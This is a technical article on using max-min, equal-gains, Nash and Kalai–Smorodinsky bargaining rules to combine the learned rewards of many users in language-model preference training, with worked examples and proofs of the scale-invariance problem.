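# Kalai–Smorodinsky and max-min rules for combining the rewards of many users

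## Rewards learned from many users, and the bargaining problem they pose

Max-min rules and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule come from bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, and choose one compromise for several people who rank the possible outcomes differently. A max-min rule selects the compromise under which the worst-off person does as well as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule measures each person's gain as a fraction of the largest gain that person could have had, and makes the smallest of those fractions as large as possible. Since 2024, researchers have applied max-min rules to the training of language models, where a single model answers many users who disagree about what a good answer looks like.

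Both rules require a number for every user and every possible outcome. For a language model, that number is a learned reward, which is the score a second model assigns to a response after being fitted to a user's choices. How well one user's scores can be compared with another's depends on how the second model is fitted.

### From one user's choices to a trained policy

Rewards are usually learned from pairwise choices, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind this kind of training.

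To turn choices into scores, most work uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The formula gives the probability that the user prefers y to y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the user is equally likely to choose either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the user chooses it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. With a difference of 10, the user picks the worse response roughly once in 22,000 comparisons. To fit the reward function, the engineer looks for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). The reward function is typically a language model whose last layer the engineer has replaced with one that outputs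 a single number.

The next stage trains the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Simply maximising the expected reward tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate and the policy can drift towards responses that it scores too highly. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are the same. The coefficient β controls how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on a known closed form for the best policy under this objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response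 by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A reward lead of 2 therefore multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse by about 7.4 when β = 1, and by about 2.7 when β = 2.

All of this assumes one user, or many users who agree. Standard practice nonetheless fits one reward function to everyone's pooled choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a small example where this goes badly. Seventy percent of users prefer option 1 to an alternative by a reward of 1, and the other thirty percent prefer the alternative by M. However large M grows, the pooled fit still ranks option 1 higher, because users who already pick the alternative almost every time cannot show a stronger preference through their choices. Aouad et al. also prove that, for normally distributed features, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the users' reward functions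 that gives the least weight to users with the strongest preferences.

The obvious remedy is to learn a separate reward function r_i for each user i, as in Park, Liu and colleagues' *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). Because single users rarely supply enough comparisons to fit a large model well, the paper uses a learned representation of responses that all users share, or groups similar users into clusters. A policy then has an expected reward J_i for each user, and somebody has to decide how to trade one user's reward against another's.

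### What the choices leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a question about tax have rewards 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt have rewards 103 and 101. Subtracting 100 from both poems' rewards leaves every predicted choice the same. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by any function of the prompt alone, and they show that equivalent functions imply the same choices and the same best policy under the KL penalty. In the closed form of that policy, the added amount multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling. A fitted reward model still outputs some level for each prompt, but the choices don't determine that level. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that rewards are comparable only between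 items connected by similar training comparisons.

The free constant is harmless with a single user, but it restricts how the rewards of several users can be combined. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) look for a function that combines the users' rewards for a response into a single score and ranks responses the same way whichever constants the fitting produced. They conclude that only a weighted sum of the rewards, plus a constant, meets this requirement. Strictly, any increasing function of such a sum also meets it, since it ranks responses in the same order. Taking the lowest reward as the score does not, because adding 5 to all of one user's rewards, which no choice can contradict, can change which user has the lowest reward and therefore how the responses rank.

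That result covers only functions that use nothing except the rewards of the response under evaluation. If we measure each user's reward relative to a baseline, such as the reward the reference model gives that user, the constant appears in both the reward and the baseline and cancels. The constants also cancel across prompts when we compare two policies, because every policy has to answer every prompt and so the constants add the same amount to J_i for each policy.

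Subtraction cannot remove the uncertainty about scale. Aouad and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry model in its older form, as a model of noisy choice in which the user gets some utility from each response, a random disturbance is added, and the user picks the response with the higher total. They follow convention and fix the spread of the disturbance at 1 for everybody, so each user's reward is measured in units of that user's own noise. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the noise vary. They model the log-odds of a choice as a weighted sum of differences in quality, divided by a temperature τ that is higher for people who choose more erratically. Doubling both the weights and τ leaves every probability unchanged, so they require each user's weights to sum to one to get a definite answer. That is a sensible way to study what a user cares about *relative* to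 other things, but it fixes how much the user cares overall by assumption.

A fitted lead of 1, the 73% case, therefore has at least two possible explanations. The user may be close to indifferent and choosing carefully, or may care a great deal and be choosing carelessly, perhaps after two hundred comparisons in one shift. Aouad and colleagues describe users whose choices vary very little as those who care most strongly or have the most informed opinion. That interpretation is consistent with their model, but the choices alone cannot establish it.

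More data of the same kind would not help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a stronger version of this point for a model in which each comparison has its own multiplier for how much attention the person paid and its own default lean towards one of the options. In that model, any set of rewards can reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly, given suitable defaults. Asking for ratings instead of choices would not remove the difficulty, because *PEBS* (2026) reports that annotators use the same 0–100 scale in different ways.

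Mistaking consistency for strength of feeling may bias the combined reward rather than just add noise, because there is some evidence that consistency is related to what people want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the most consistent annotators in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgements, gave significantly higher harm ratings than the least consistent ones. If the same link holds in pairwise choices, adding up fitted rewards would give strict judges extra weight for being consistent.

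Training pipelines often impose a scale on rewards without trying to discover one. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, standardises rewards by their mean and variance within a group of responses to the same prompt. Standardising each user's rewards separately in this way would give them all the same spread. But the variance used for scaling depends on which responses the model happened to sample, and a user who hardly cares which response they get would end up with rewards as widely spread as those of a user who cares a lot.

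In the setting of *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), an observer infers rewards from a person's best course of action, and so can never distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Because doubling one person's rewards may change which policy has the highest total, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia strongly prefer methods that are unaffected by such changes. They also note that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted whether one person's utility can be compared with another's at all. Bradley–Terry data carry slightly more information, because the noise gives each user's rewards a unit, but that unit is specific to the user and does not provide a common scale.

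Liu and colleagues note that models of consistency usually give each annotator a single number for all contexts, though the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. If so, the unit changes from prompt to prompt within one user's reward, and J_i, which averages over prompts, gives more weight to the subjects on which that user chooses consistently. Rescaling J_i as a whole cannot correct this, so a rule indifferent to each user's scale would not correct it either.

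### The bargaining problem

Bargaining theory can frame the choice between users without first adding their rewards. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point.

The feasible set contains every combination of expected rewards (J_1, …, J_n) that some available policy can produce. It is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Choosing between two policies with a weighted coin toss can reach any point on the line between their rewards, because each user's expected reward is then the corresponding weighted average. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formal version for problems with finitely many states and actions. There, a policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state. These lists form a convex set with the deterministic policies at its corners, and expected reward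 is linear on that set. A cap on the KL divergence from the reference model shrinks the feasible set but leaves it convex, because the divergence of a mixture of two policies is never more than the weighted average of their divergences. The mixture must be of response probabilities, since averaging the weights of two neural networks may not give a point on that line.

The disagreement point d = (d_1, …, d_n) is what each party gets if there is no deal. In a negotiation between a firm and a union, it might be what each would get from a strike. Users of a language model have no actual negotiation that could break down, so here d is a modelling choice. The usual choice is the users' expected rewards under the reference model, which they would have had without any preference training. Subtracting d also cancels the arbitrary constants in the rewards. Other baselines would cancel them too. For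 example, Alamdari and colleagues scale everyone's rewards from 0 to 1, with zero set at the worst policy for each person. The choice of baseline can change the outcome, so it needs its own justification.

These two ingredients determine the ideal point m = (m_1, …, m_n). Each m_i is the most that user i could get if the policy served only that user, under the same limits as the bargain, including any cap on the KL divergence. The difference m_i − d_i is the most user i could gain. Usually no policy gives every user their m_i at once, and if one did, the users would have nothing to bargain over.

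A policy is Pareto optimal when no available policy makes one user better off without making another worse off. It is weakly Pareto optimal when no available policy makes *every* user better off, so it may still be possible to help some users without harming the rest. The Pareto optimal points form the frontier of the feasible set. The rules differ in which point they select, and some may select a point that is not on the frontier.

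John Nash posed the problem in this form in 1950. He showed that only one solution satisfies four conditions, which include Pareto optimality, scale invariance (multiplying or shifting one party's utilities does not alter the agreement) and independence of irrelevant alternatives (removing options nobody would have chosen changes nothing). That solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1975, arguing that a party who gives up a very good option has a claim to something in return. Building on Howard Raiffa's 1953 work on arbitration, they replaced it with a monotonicity requirement and arrived at the rule of equal fractions. In 1977, Kalai instead kept independence and gave up scale invariance, which leads to equal gains, and he noted that this is close to the egalitarian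 ideas of the philosopher John Rawls. Chakraborty and colleagues brought max-min to the preference training of language models in February 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF. Park and colleagues followed in May with leximin, which raises the worst-off user first, then the second worst-off among the choices that remain, and so on.

### An example with two users

Take one prompt, four possible responses and two users with these rewards:

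| Response | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The reference model always gives D. A policy is then just four probabilities, with J_1 = 10·p(A) + 8·p(C) and J_2 = p(B) + 0.5·p(C). The example leaves out the KL penalty and allows every mixture of the four responses. (Taken literally, a reference model that never gives A would make the penalty infinite for any policy that sometimes does.)

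The horizontal axis shows user 1's expected reward and the vertical axis shows user 2's. The disagreement point, D, is at (0, 0). The frontier starts at B, (0, 1), where user 2 has the best possible result and user 1 has nothing. It slopes gently down to C, (8, 0.5), and then more steeply to A, (10, 0). User 1 gains 16 for every unit that user 2 gives up between B and C, and 4 between C and A. Because the frontier bulges outwards at C, C is better than randomizing between A and B. A mixture of A and B that gives user 1 the same 8 leaves user 2 with only 0.2. The feasible set is the region with corners D, B, C and A. The ideal point, (10, 1), is well outside it.

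Adding the two users' rewards gives 10 for A, 8.5 for C, 1 for B and 0 for D. A policy that mixes responses gets a weighted average of these totals, so the sum is highest when the policy always gives A. User 2's expected reward is then zero, the same as under the reference model, so user 2 gains nothing from training that used their data. Switching to C would reduce user 1's gain by a fifth and give user 2 half of their maximum possible gain.

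Whether that makes A a bad choice depends on what user 2's single unit is worth. By the Bradley–Terry formula, user 2 picks B over D about 73% of the time. If all of user 2's rewards are multiplied by 10 and user 2's choices are assumed to be ten times as noisy, the figure is still 73%. Any other positive multiplier fits the choices equally well if the noise is scaled to match, but the multiplier affects which option the sum selects. The sum selects A when the multiplier is below 4, C when it is between 4 and 16, and B when it is above 16. With a multiplier of 10, for example, the total is 13 for C and 10 each for A and B.

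## Theory: why max-min depends on how each user's rewards are scaled

Under a sum of rewards, scaling up a user's rewards brings the chosen policy closer to what that user wants. It has the opposite effect under a max-min rule, which raises the lowest reward, because a user with large rewards seldom has the lowest. Switching from a sum to a max-min rule therefore protects user 2 in the example above, but the outcome still depends on how each user's rewards are scaled, which the recorded choices don't determine.

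### Raw max-min and equal gains

Two rules are called max-min. The raw max-min rule chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest expected reward J_i among users. The equal-gains rule, which economists call the egalitarian rule, first subtracts each user's disagreement point d_i, then chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest gain J_i − d_i.

In the example both disagreement points are zero, so the two rules agree. As we move along the frontier from B, user 1's reward rises and user 2's falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Between B and C, user 2 gets J_2 = 1 − J_1/16. Setting this equal to J_1 gives each user 16/17, or about 0.94. The policy that achieves this gives response B with probability 15/17 and response C with probability 2/17. User 1 gets about 9% of their maximum of 10, while user 2 gets about 94% of their maximum of 1.

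Multiplying all of user 2's rewards by 10 is equally consistent with user 2's choices, but the same rule now gives each user 6.15, which is 62% of the best case for both. User 1 gains much from the change and user 2 loses about a third, although neither user's preferences have changed. In general, the user with the larger numbers gets less, because that user needs a smaller share of their best case to reach any given number.

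Other multipliers lead to other outcomes. If k is the multiplier on user 2's rewards, user 1 gets 16k/(16 + k) for k up to 16 and 10k/(4 + k) for larger k. Some positive k produces each point on the frontier between B and A, except the two endpoints. So unless there is a reason to prefer one multiplier, the equal-gains rule hardly narrows the choice.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, shows the same effect in a negotiation over a tariff between the European Union and a country that wants to join. The tariff t lies between 0 and 1, the country's payoff is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and both get zero if the talks fail. The equal-gains rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If we write the Union's payoff as 2(1 − t) instead, the tariff rises to 2/3, so doubling one side's numbers makes the deal worse for that side. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky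 rules, the tariff stays at 1/2.

The raw rule also depends on the arbitrary constant in each user's rewards. If we add 1 to all of user 2's rewards, the two users' rewards meet at 1.88. User 1's reward doubles, while user 2's falls from 0.94 to 0.88 after we subtract the added 1. The table shows the outcomes of several such changes, with user 2's reward always converted back to the original units.

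| Change to user 2's rewards | Raw max-min (user 1, user 2) | Equal gains (user 1, user 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Subtract 1 | 0, 1 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Add 1 | 1.88, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Add 10 | 10, 0 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Multiply by 10 | 6.15, 0.62 | 6.15, 0.62 |

A constant alone can thus switch the raw rule from always giving B to always giving A. The raw rule can also leave a user worse off than under the reference model, because someone whose rewards start high may lose some without becoming the lowest. Subtracting d_i fixes both problems but does not remove the multiplier.

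A method can be unaffected by adding the same constant to every user's rewards but still be sensitive to adding a different constant for each user. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose among candidate responses with a soft minimum over raters' scores, an average that gives low scores extra weight. They note that adding the same constant to every rater's scores leaves their penalty for disagreement unchanged, which they consider desirable because the data often determine a learned reward model only up to a multiplier and a constant. But when a separate reward model is fitted for each user, each model has its own constant, and shifting one user's scores changes the penalty.

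### Kalai's theorem: fixed rates of exchange

Kalai's 1977 theorem shows what a rule must give up to keep the appeal of equal gains without needing a common scale. The theorem's central condition is strong monotonicity, which requires that no user ends up worse off when more options become available and the disagreement point stays the same. For a language model, loosening the cap on the KL divergence while keeping the same reference model could add such options. Under a rule without strong monotonicity, this change might leave some user worse off and give them good reason to object.

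In the version Kıbrıs presents, equal gains is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity and three milder conditions. The first is that the outcome is weakly Pareto optimal. The second, symmetry, is that users gain equally whenever swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. The third is that adding a constant to a user's rewards and disagreement point adds the same constant to that user's outcome. The theorem also assumes that if an outcome is feasible, so is any outcome that gives users less, as long as no user falls below the disagreement point.

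For two users, we can prove this by first shifting the rewards so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). Suppose the equal-gains outcome is then (3, 3). We start with a smaller problem whose feasible set is the square with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). Swapping the users doesn't change this square, so by symmetry they must gain equally, and by weak Pareto optimality the outcome must be (3, 3). The original feasible set contains the square, so by strong monotonicity both users must get at least 3 in the original problem too. If (3, 3) is Pareto optimal there, no other outcome is possible. If it is only weakly Pareto optimal, one user might still get more than 3. To rule this out, we enlarge the feasible set slightly so that the equal-gains outcome moves up to, say, (3.01, 3.01) and becomes Pareto optimal. By strong monotonicity, neither user can get more than 3.01 in the original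 problem, and since the enlargement can be as small as we like, neither can get more than 3.

Without symmetry, the theorem leads to a family of rules called the proportional solutions. *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) defines each one by a fixed list of numbers p = (p_1, …, p_n). The users' gains are t·p_1, …, t·p_n, where t is as large as the feasible set allows. With p = (1, 2), for example, user 2 gains two units for every unit that user 1 gains, whatever the options are.

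A small example shows why strong monotonicity rules out a rate that varies with the options. Suppose a rule gives gains of (3, 3) in one problem and (4, 2) in another, and both outcomes are feasible in both problems. Now consider a third problem that has only the options common to the first two. It has no options that either of the first two lacks, so neither user may gain more in it than in either of them. User 1 can therefore get at most 3 and user 2 at most 2. But the third problem also contains a coin toss between (3, 3) and (4, 2), which gives (3.5, 2.5) on average and is better for both users. The rule would therefore violate weak Pareto optimality.

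Other conditions lead to the same family, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of axioms. Carvalho reports a version that Alvin Roth sharpened in 1979. It replaces strong monotonicity with independence of irrelevant alternatives, individual monotonicity and some technical requirements. Bossert and Peters (2021), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, start from a condition on the disagreement point.

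A proportional rule follows a straight line from the disagreement point in a fixed direction until it reaches the frontier. Multiplying user 2's rewards by 10 stretches the frontier upwards but does not move the line, so the line meets the frontier at a different policy. Rescaling leaves the chosen policy unchanged only when the line runs along one of the axes. Such a line corresponds to a dictatorial rule, which gives one user as much as possible and leaves everybody else at the disagreement point. Kıbrıs confirms that this rule is both scale invariant and strongly monotonic. A rule that treats the users alike cannot have both properties.

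Kalai's subtitle was "interpersonal utility comparisons", and fixed rates are such a comparison. For example, a rule might match one unit for user 1 with two units for user 2 in every problem. *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions* (Samet, 1985) makes the connection exact. A proportional rule with unequal numbers p_i is the equal-gains rule applied after dividing each user's rewards by p_i. Choosing weights is therefore the same decision as choosing units, and an engineer who leaves all the weights at 1 is also choosing how to compare users' rewards.

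Max-min's dependence on scale is a strength if a common scale exists. If user 2 benefits ten times as much from each of the original units, then user 2 needs only a modest share of their best case to draw level with user 1, and an egalitarian should want the move from 94% to 62%. A scale-invariant rule would have to ignore the difference in benefit. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, similarly object that the axiom allowing each party's utility to be rescaled separately arguably rules out the comparisons needed to judge fairness. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes the opposite case that there is no reason to equalize the numbers if they have no common meaning. Both are right on their own assumptions, so the choice of rule depends on whether anybody can supply a common scale.

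The value of strong monotonicity also depends on the setting. According to *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules satisfy it too when two people divide a single good, but not when they divide two or more. A model that answers questions about tax, medicine and poetry seems closer to the case with several goods, because users may care most about different subjects.

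### Where a common scale could come from

The easiest option is to keep the scale from the Bradley–Terry fit, so that a given difference in reward between two answers means the same choice probability for every user. If the trained model and the reference model each always give a single answer, equal gains then make all users equally likely to prefer the trained model's answer. Equal gains do not guarantee this when a model mixes several answers. In the example, both users gain 0.94, but user 1 would prefer the new policy's answer to D about 56% of the time and user 2 about 72%, because user 1's whole gain comes from a large improvement that occurs two times in seventeen.

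The fitted scale also treats all users as equally noisy. If user 2 had the same preferences but chose twice as carefully, user 2's fitted rewards would double, and the equal-gains rule would raise user 1 from 0.94 to 1.78 and lower user 2 from 0.94 to 0.89 in the original units. The rule would therefore penalise careful annotators, and anyone who understood it would have a motive to seem indifferent. If strict judges tend to be more consistent, as in the PluriHarms data, equalising gains would favour lenient ones.

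Another option is to divide each user's rewards by their standard deviation. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) do this before taking a soft minimum, although they combine objectives, such as correctness and formatting, rather than users. They standardise because, when they trained a small model to call software tools using the sum of the raw rewards, the correctness reward swamped a yes-or-no reward for correct formatting, and formatting began to improve only at step 25. Formatting improved earlier when they standardised the rewards first.

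Applied to users, this would assume everyone has the same amount at stake in the sampled responses. Suppose the model samples each of the four responses in the example once. User 1's standard deviation is then about 11 times user 2's. After each user's rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the equal-gains rule gives 65% of the best case to user 1 and 59% to user 2. If the sample instead contains B twice, C and D once each, and no A, the figures become 55% and 66%, even though the users and the feasible set are the same.

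Full standardising, as in *RVPO*, also subtracts each reward's average over the sampled responses. When the rewards belong to users, this replaces the reference model with a baseline that moves as the policy changes. Each user's standardised rewards then average zero within every group of responses, whether the model serves that user well or badly. Taking the minimum therefore steers training away from responses that are unusually bad for some user, but it does not show which user is worst off *overall*, even though the rule is supposed to help that user.

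Standardising also gives a mostly noisy reward the same spread as a reliable one, so the noise may then determine the minimum. Montero and colleagues tested this by adding label noise at a rate of 0.5 to one criterion in a medical grading rubric. The corrupted criterion received 2.1 times an equal share of the weight with a hard minimum, and about 1.2 times an equal share with their soft minimum. A user with a poorly fitted reward model might also have disproportionate influence. Dividing by the possible gain m_i − d_i, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does, at least removes the dependence on the sample.

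An outside unit such as money has a clearer meaning. Rachmilevitch describes a case where a person's utility is the value they put on their share of some resource plus the money they hold, so that utility measures willingness to pay. The model's operator could ask each user what they would pay to have the trained policy instead of the reference model. This assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, which is hard to believe when one user is a student and another is a law firm. Because the student can offer only a little, equalising gains in dollars would give the student a larger fraction of their best case than the firm gets of its own, while maximising the sum of dollars would favour the firm.

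*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that when two parties can pay each other and both have enough of a transferable resource, the frontier becomes a straight line, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both reduce to maximising the total surplus and splitting it equally. If each unit of reward in the example is worth a dollar, the policy should always give A, which is worth 10 to user 1, and user 1 should pay half of that to user 2. Each ends up with 5, compared with 0.94 under equal gains without payments. Users of a language model rarely have a way to pay one another, though, so money could at most serve as a common unit for measuring their rewards.

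The last option is to settle the scale by moral judgement. As Chen and Hooker explain, Rawls meant his principle of favouring the worst-off to apply to the design of social institutions and the distribution of primary goods, the things any rational person would want, rather than to the satisfaction of preferences. An operator might similarly decide that a wrong answer about a drug dose counts equally whoever receives it, and measure each user's position by the rate of such errors. This makes the comparison public and open to argument, but it discards most of the information in the preference data, and people who disagree about which errors are serious will disagree about the scale.

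Even on a scale that everybody accepts, max-min can deny one user a large gain to spare another a small loss. Suppose one unit of the original numbers matters equally to both users. Moving from the equal-gains outcome to C would give user 1 another 7.06 and take only 0.44 from user 2, yet a max-min rule rejects any such trade, however lopsided. Chen and Hooker want priority for those in greatest need, "but not at unlimited cost". They build on an earlier method by Hooker and Williams that gives priority to everyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest. A Δ of zero gives the plain sum, and a very large Δ gives max-min. Since Δ is a quantity of utility, this compromise also needs the common scale.

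### The scale implied by the Nash solution

One can also look for a scale inside the bargaining problem itself. The Nash solution maximises the product of the users' gains, and some rescaling of the users' rewards makes it both the equal-gains outcome and an outcome with the highest total. Rachmilevitch credits John Harsanyi with establishing this in 1959 and Lloyd Shapley with a slightly more general version in 1969. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, uses this property to argue for the Nash solution.

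The scale comes from dividing each user's gain by that user's gain at the Nash solution, so everyone gains exactly 1 there. If some other policy had a higher total, mixing a little of it into the Nash policy would raise the product too, because when all gains equal 1, a small change in the gains changes the product and the sum by almost the same amount. But the Nash policy already has the largest product, so no policy can have a higher total. The converse also holds. If some scale gives every user a gain of 1 at an outcome with the highest total, that outcome is the Nash solution. Under any other policy that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, the gains average at most 1, so their product is at most 1.

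In the example, the Nash solution is C, where the users gain 8 and 0.5, for a product of 4. The matching scale multiplies user 2's rewards by 16. C then gives each user a gain of 8, which makes it the equal-gains outcome. Its total of 16 ties with B's for the highest.

This multiplier depends on which responses are available, so it doesn't measure how much user 2 cares. If we remove response C from the example, the Nash solution becomes an even mixture of A and B, with gains of 5 and 0.5, and the multiplier falls from 16 to 10, although neither user's feelings have changed. For the broader class of games in which subgroups can also make deals, Samet draws the same contrast between Harsanyi's solution, whose weights are derived from each game, and a proportional rule, whose weights are fixed in advance. Strong monotonicity rules out a rate of exchange between users that changes with the options,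 and the Nash solution violates it.

For two users, the Nash solution still gives some protection when the scale is unknown. Rachmilevitch cites a result that it always gives each user at least the smaller of the amounts they would get from the sum and from the equal-gains rule, and that no other continuous, scale-invariant rule does so. Because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale, this guarantee holds whichever scale is right. For example, with a multiplier of 10, the sum selects C, and equal gains leads to 6.15 for user 1 and 0.62 for user 2 in the original units. The guaranteed amounts are then 6.15 and 0.5, and C provides both. With three or more users, no scale-invariant rule can give this guarantee.

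## Theory: the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for two users

The Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) rule sets the scale for each user's reward from what that user gets without a compromise and the most that user could get. We can find both before choosing a policy, whereas we can find the scale implied by the Nash solution only after we know which policy that solution selects.

### Equal fractions of the possible gain

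The rule selects the policy for which the lowest of the users' fractions

(J_i − d_i)/(m_i − d_i)

is as high as possible. The denominator is the user's possible gain. With two users the fractions come out equal. As we move along the frontier, one user's fraction rises while the other's falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they meet. On a graph, we draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and stop where it leaves the feasible set.

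Suppose we multiply one user's rewards by a positive number a and add a constant b. The user's expected reward, disagreement point and ideal point all change in the same way, so the fraction becomes

[(aJ + b) − (ad + b)] / [(am + b) − (ad + b)]

= a(J − d) / a(m − d) = (J − d)/(m − d).

Subtraction removes the constant and division removes the multiplier, even if each user has a different a and b. The result therefore doesn't depend on these two quantities, which pairwise choices don't determine.

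In the running example, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (10, 1), so giving both users the same fraction of their best case means J_2 = J_1/10. The frontier between B and C is J_2 = 1 − J_1/16. These lines meet at J_1 = 6.15 and J_2 = 0.615, where each user gets 62% of their best case. The policy gives response C about 77% of the time and B about 23%.

The equal-gains rule produced the same policy in the previous section when we multiplied user 2's rewards by 10. This raised user 2's possible gain to 10, the same as user 1's. The KS rule is the equal-gains rule applied after rescaling each user's rewards so that everyone has the same possible gain.

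The Nash solution is also unaffected by rescaling, and it chooses C, where user 1 gets 80% of their best case and user 2 gets 50%. So scale invariance is not enough to decide how to divide the gains, and we need another reason to prefer equal fractions to the largest product.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, use the formula outside language models, to fit one predictor for several demographic groups. Their disagreement point is the error of a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. They maximise the smallest share of the possible reduction in error that any group receives. They use shares because comparing absolute reductions assumes that a unit of loss means the same thing for every group, and the same reason applies to users' rewards.

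### The 1975 theorem and its proof

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that exactly one rule for two users satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Individual monotonicity means that a user does not lose from new options that leave the other user's ideal point and the disagreement point unchanged.

We have to check that the KS rule satisfies the conditions and then that nothing else does. Scale invariance follows from the algebra above, and symmetry is immediate. For Pareto optimality, suppose some policy gave user 1 more than the KS policy does and user 2 the same. We could then mix in a little of the policy that is best for user 2. User 2 would now get more than under the KS policy, and so would user 1 if the added share were small enough. Both fractions would be higher, which contradicts the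 choice of the KS policy. (With three or more users the added policy might hurt a third person, and the argument breaks down.)

To show individual monotonicity, set the disagreement point at zero and suppose new options appear that do not change user 2's ideal point. User 1's ideal point cannot fall. If user 1's reward fell, user 1's fraction would fall, and since the fractions are equal, user 2's fraction and reward would fall too. But the old policy is still available and gives both users more, so the rule could not have chosen the new policy.

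We can follow Kıbrıs's proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms, using the numbers from the running example. We divide user 1's rewards by 10, which puts the ideal point at (1, 1), response C at (0.8, 0.5) and the KS outcome at (0.615, 0.615). Next we consider a smaller problem whose feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.615, 0.615). Swapping the users does not change this problem, so by symmetry they must get equal amounts, and by Pareto optimality the outcome must be (0.615, 0.615).

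The full problem contains the smaller one, and the ideal point is (1, 1) in both. By individual monotonicity, neither user can get less than 0.615 in the full problem. The KS outcome, (0.615, 0.615), is Pareto optimal there, so no other outcome gives both users at least 0.615. By scale invariance, we can undo the division by 10 and get (6.15, 0.615). The same steps work for any two-user problem if rewards can be discarded down to the disagreement point.

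The proof needs only a weaker monotonicity condition than the theorem assumes, because each user's ideal point is the same in both problems. Under the weaker condition, adding options must not make any user worse off if *every* user's ideal point stays the same. Kıbrıs credits Alvin Roth with noticing in 1979 that this condition is enough.

The KS solution satisfies every condition on Nash's list except independence of irrelevant alternatives. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) correctly defines KS as replacing the independence axiom with monotonicity, but incorrectly states in a worked example and a summary table that KS is not scale invariant. The algebra above shows that KS is scale invariant.

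The worked example shows where the confusion may have come from. Two people divide a pie. One person's utility is their share x, and the other is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the remaining share. The Nash solution gives the risk-averse person a third of the pie, and KS gives them about 38%. If we double that person's utility, their coordinate of the ideal point doubles too, and KS still gives them 38%. Taking the square root is a nonlinear change, so it does more than rescale the utility. It affects the split under both rules, since each would divide the pie in half if both people were risk-neutral.

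This limit matters for learned rewards. If one user's reward model flattens out near the top, so that a good answer and an excellent one get almost the same score, both rules will tend to give that user less. More generally, under either rule, a bargainer does better against an opponent whose utility is more concave. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved this in 1981, and Kıbrıs reports the result.

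### When more options become available

The Nash solution violates individual monotonicity, as a small example shows. Suppose the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). The set is symmetric, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both choose (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose a new response gives user 1 a reward of 1 and user 2 a reward of 0.7. The point (0.75, 0.75) then lies just inside the new frontier, the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7).

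After this change, for any reward we promise user 1, the most that user 2 can get is at least as high as before, and usually higher. Both ideal points are still 1. But the new response has a product of rewards of 0.7, compared with 0.5625 for the old compromise, so the Nash solution switches to it and user 2's reward drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The KS solution instead raises both users' rewards to 0.77.

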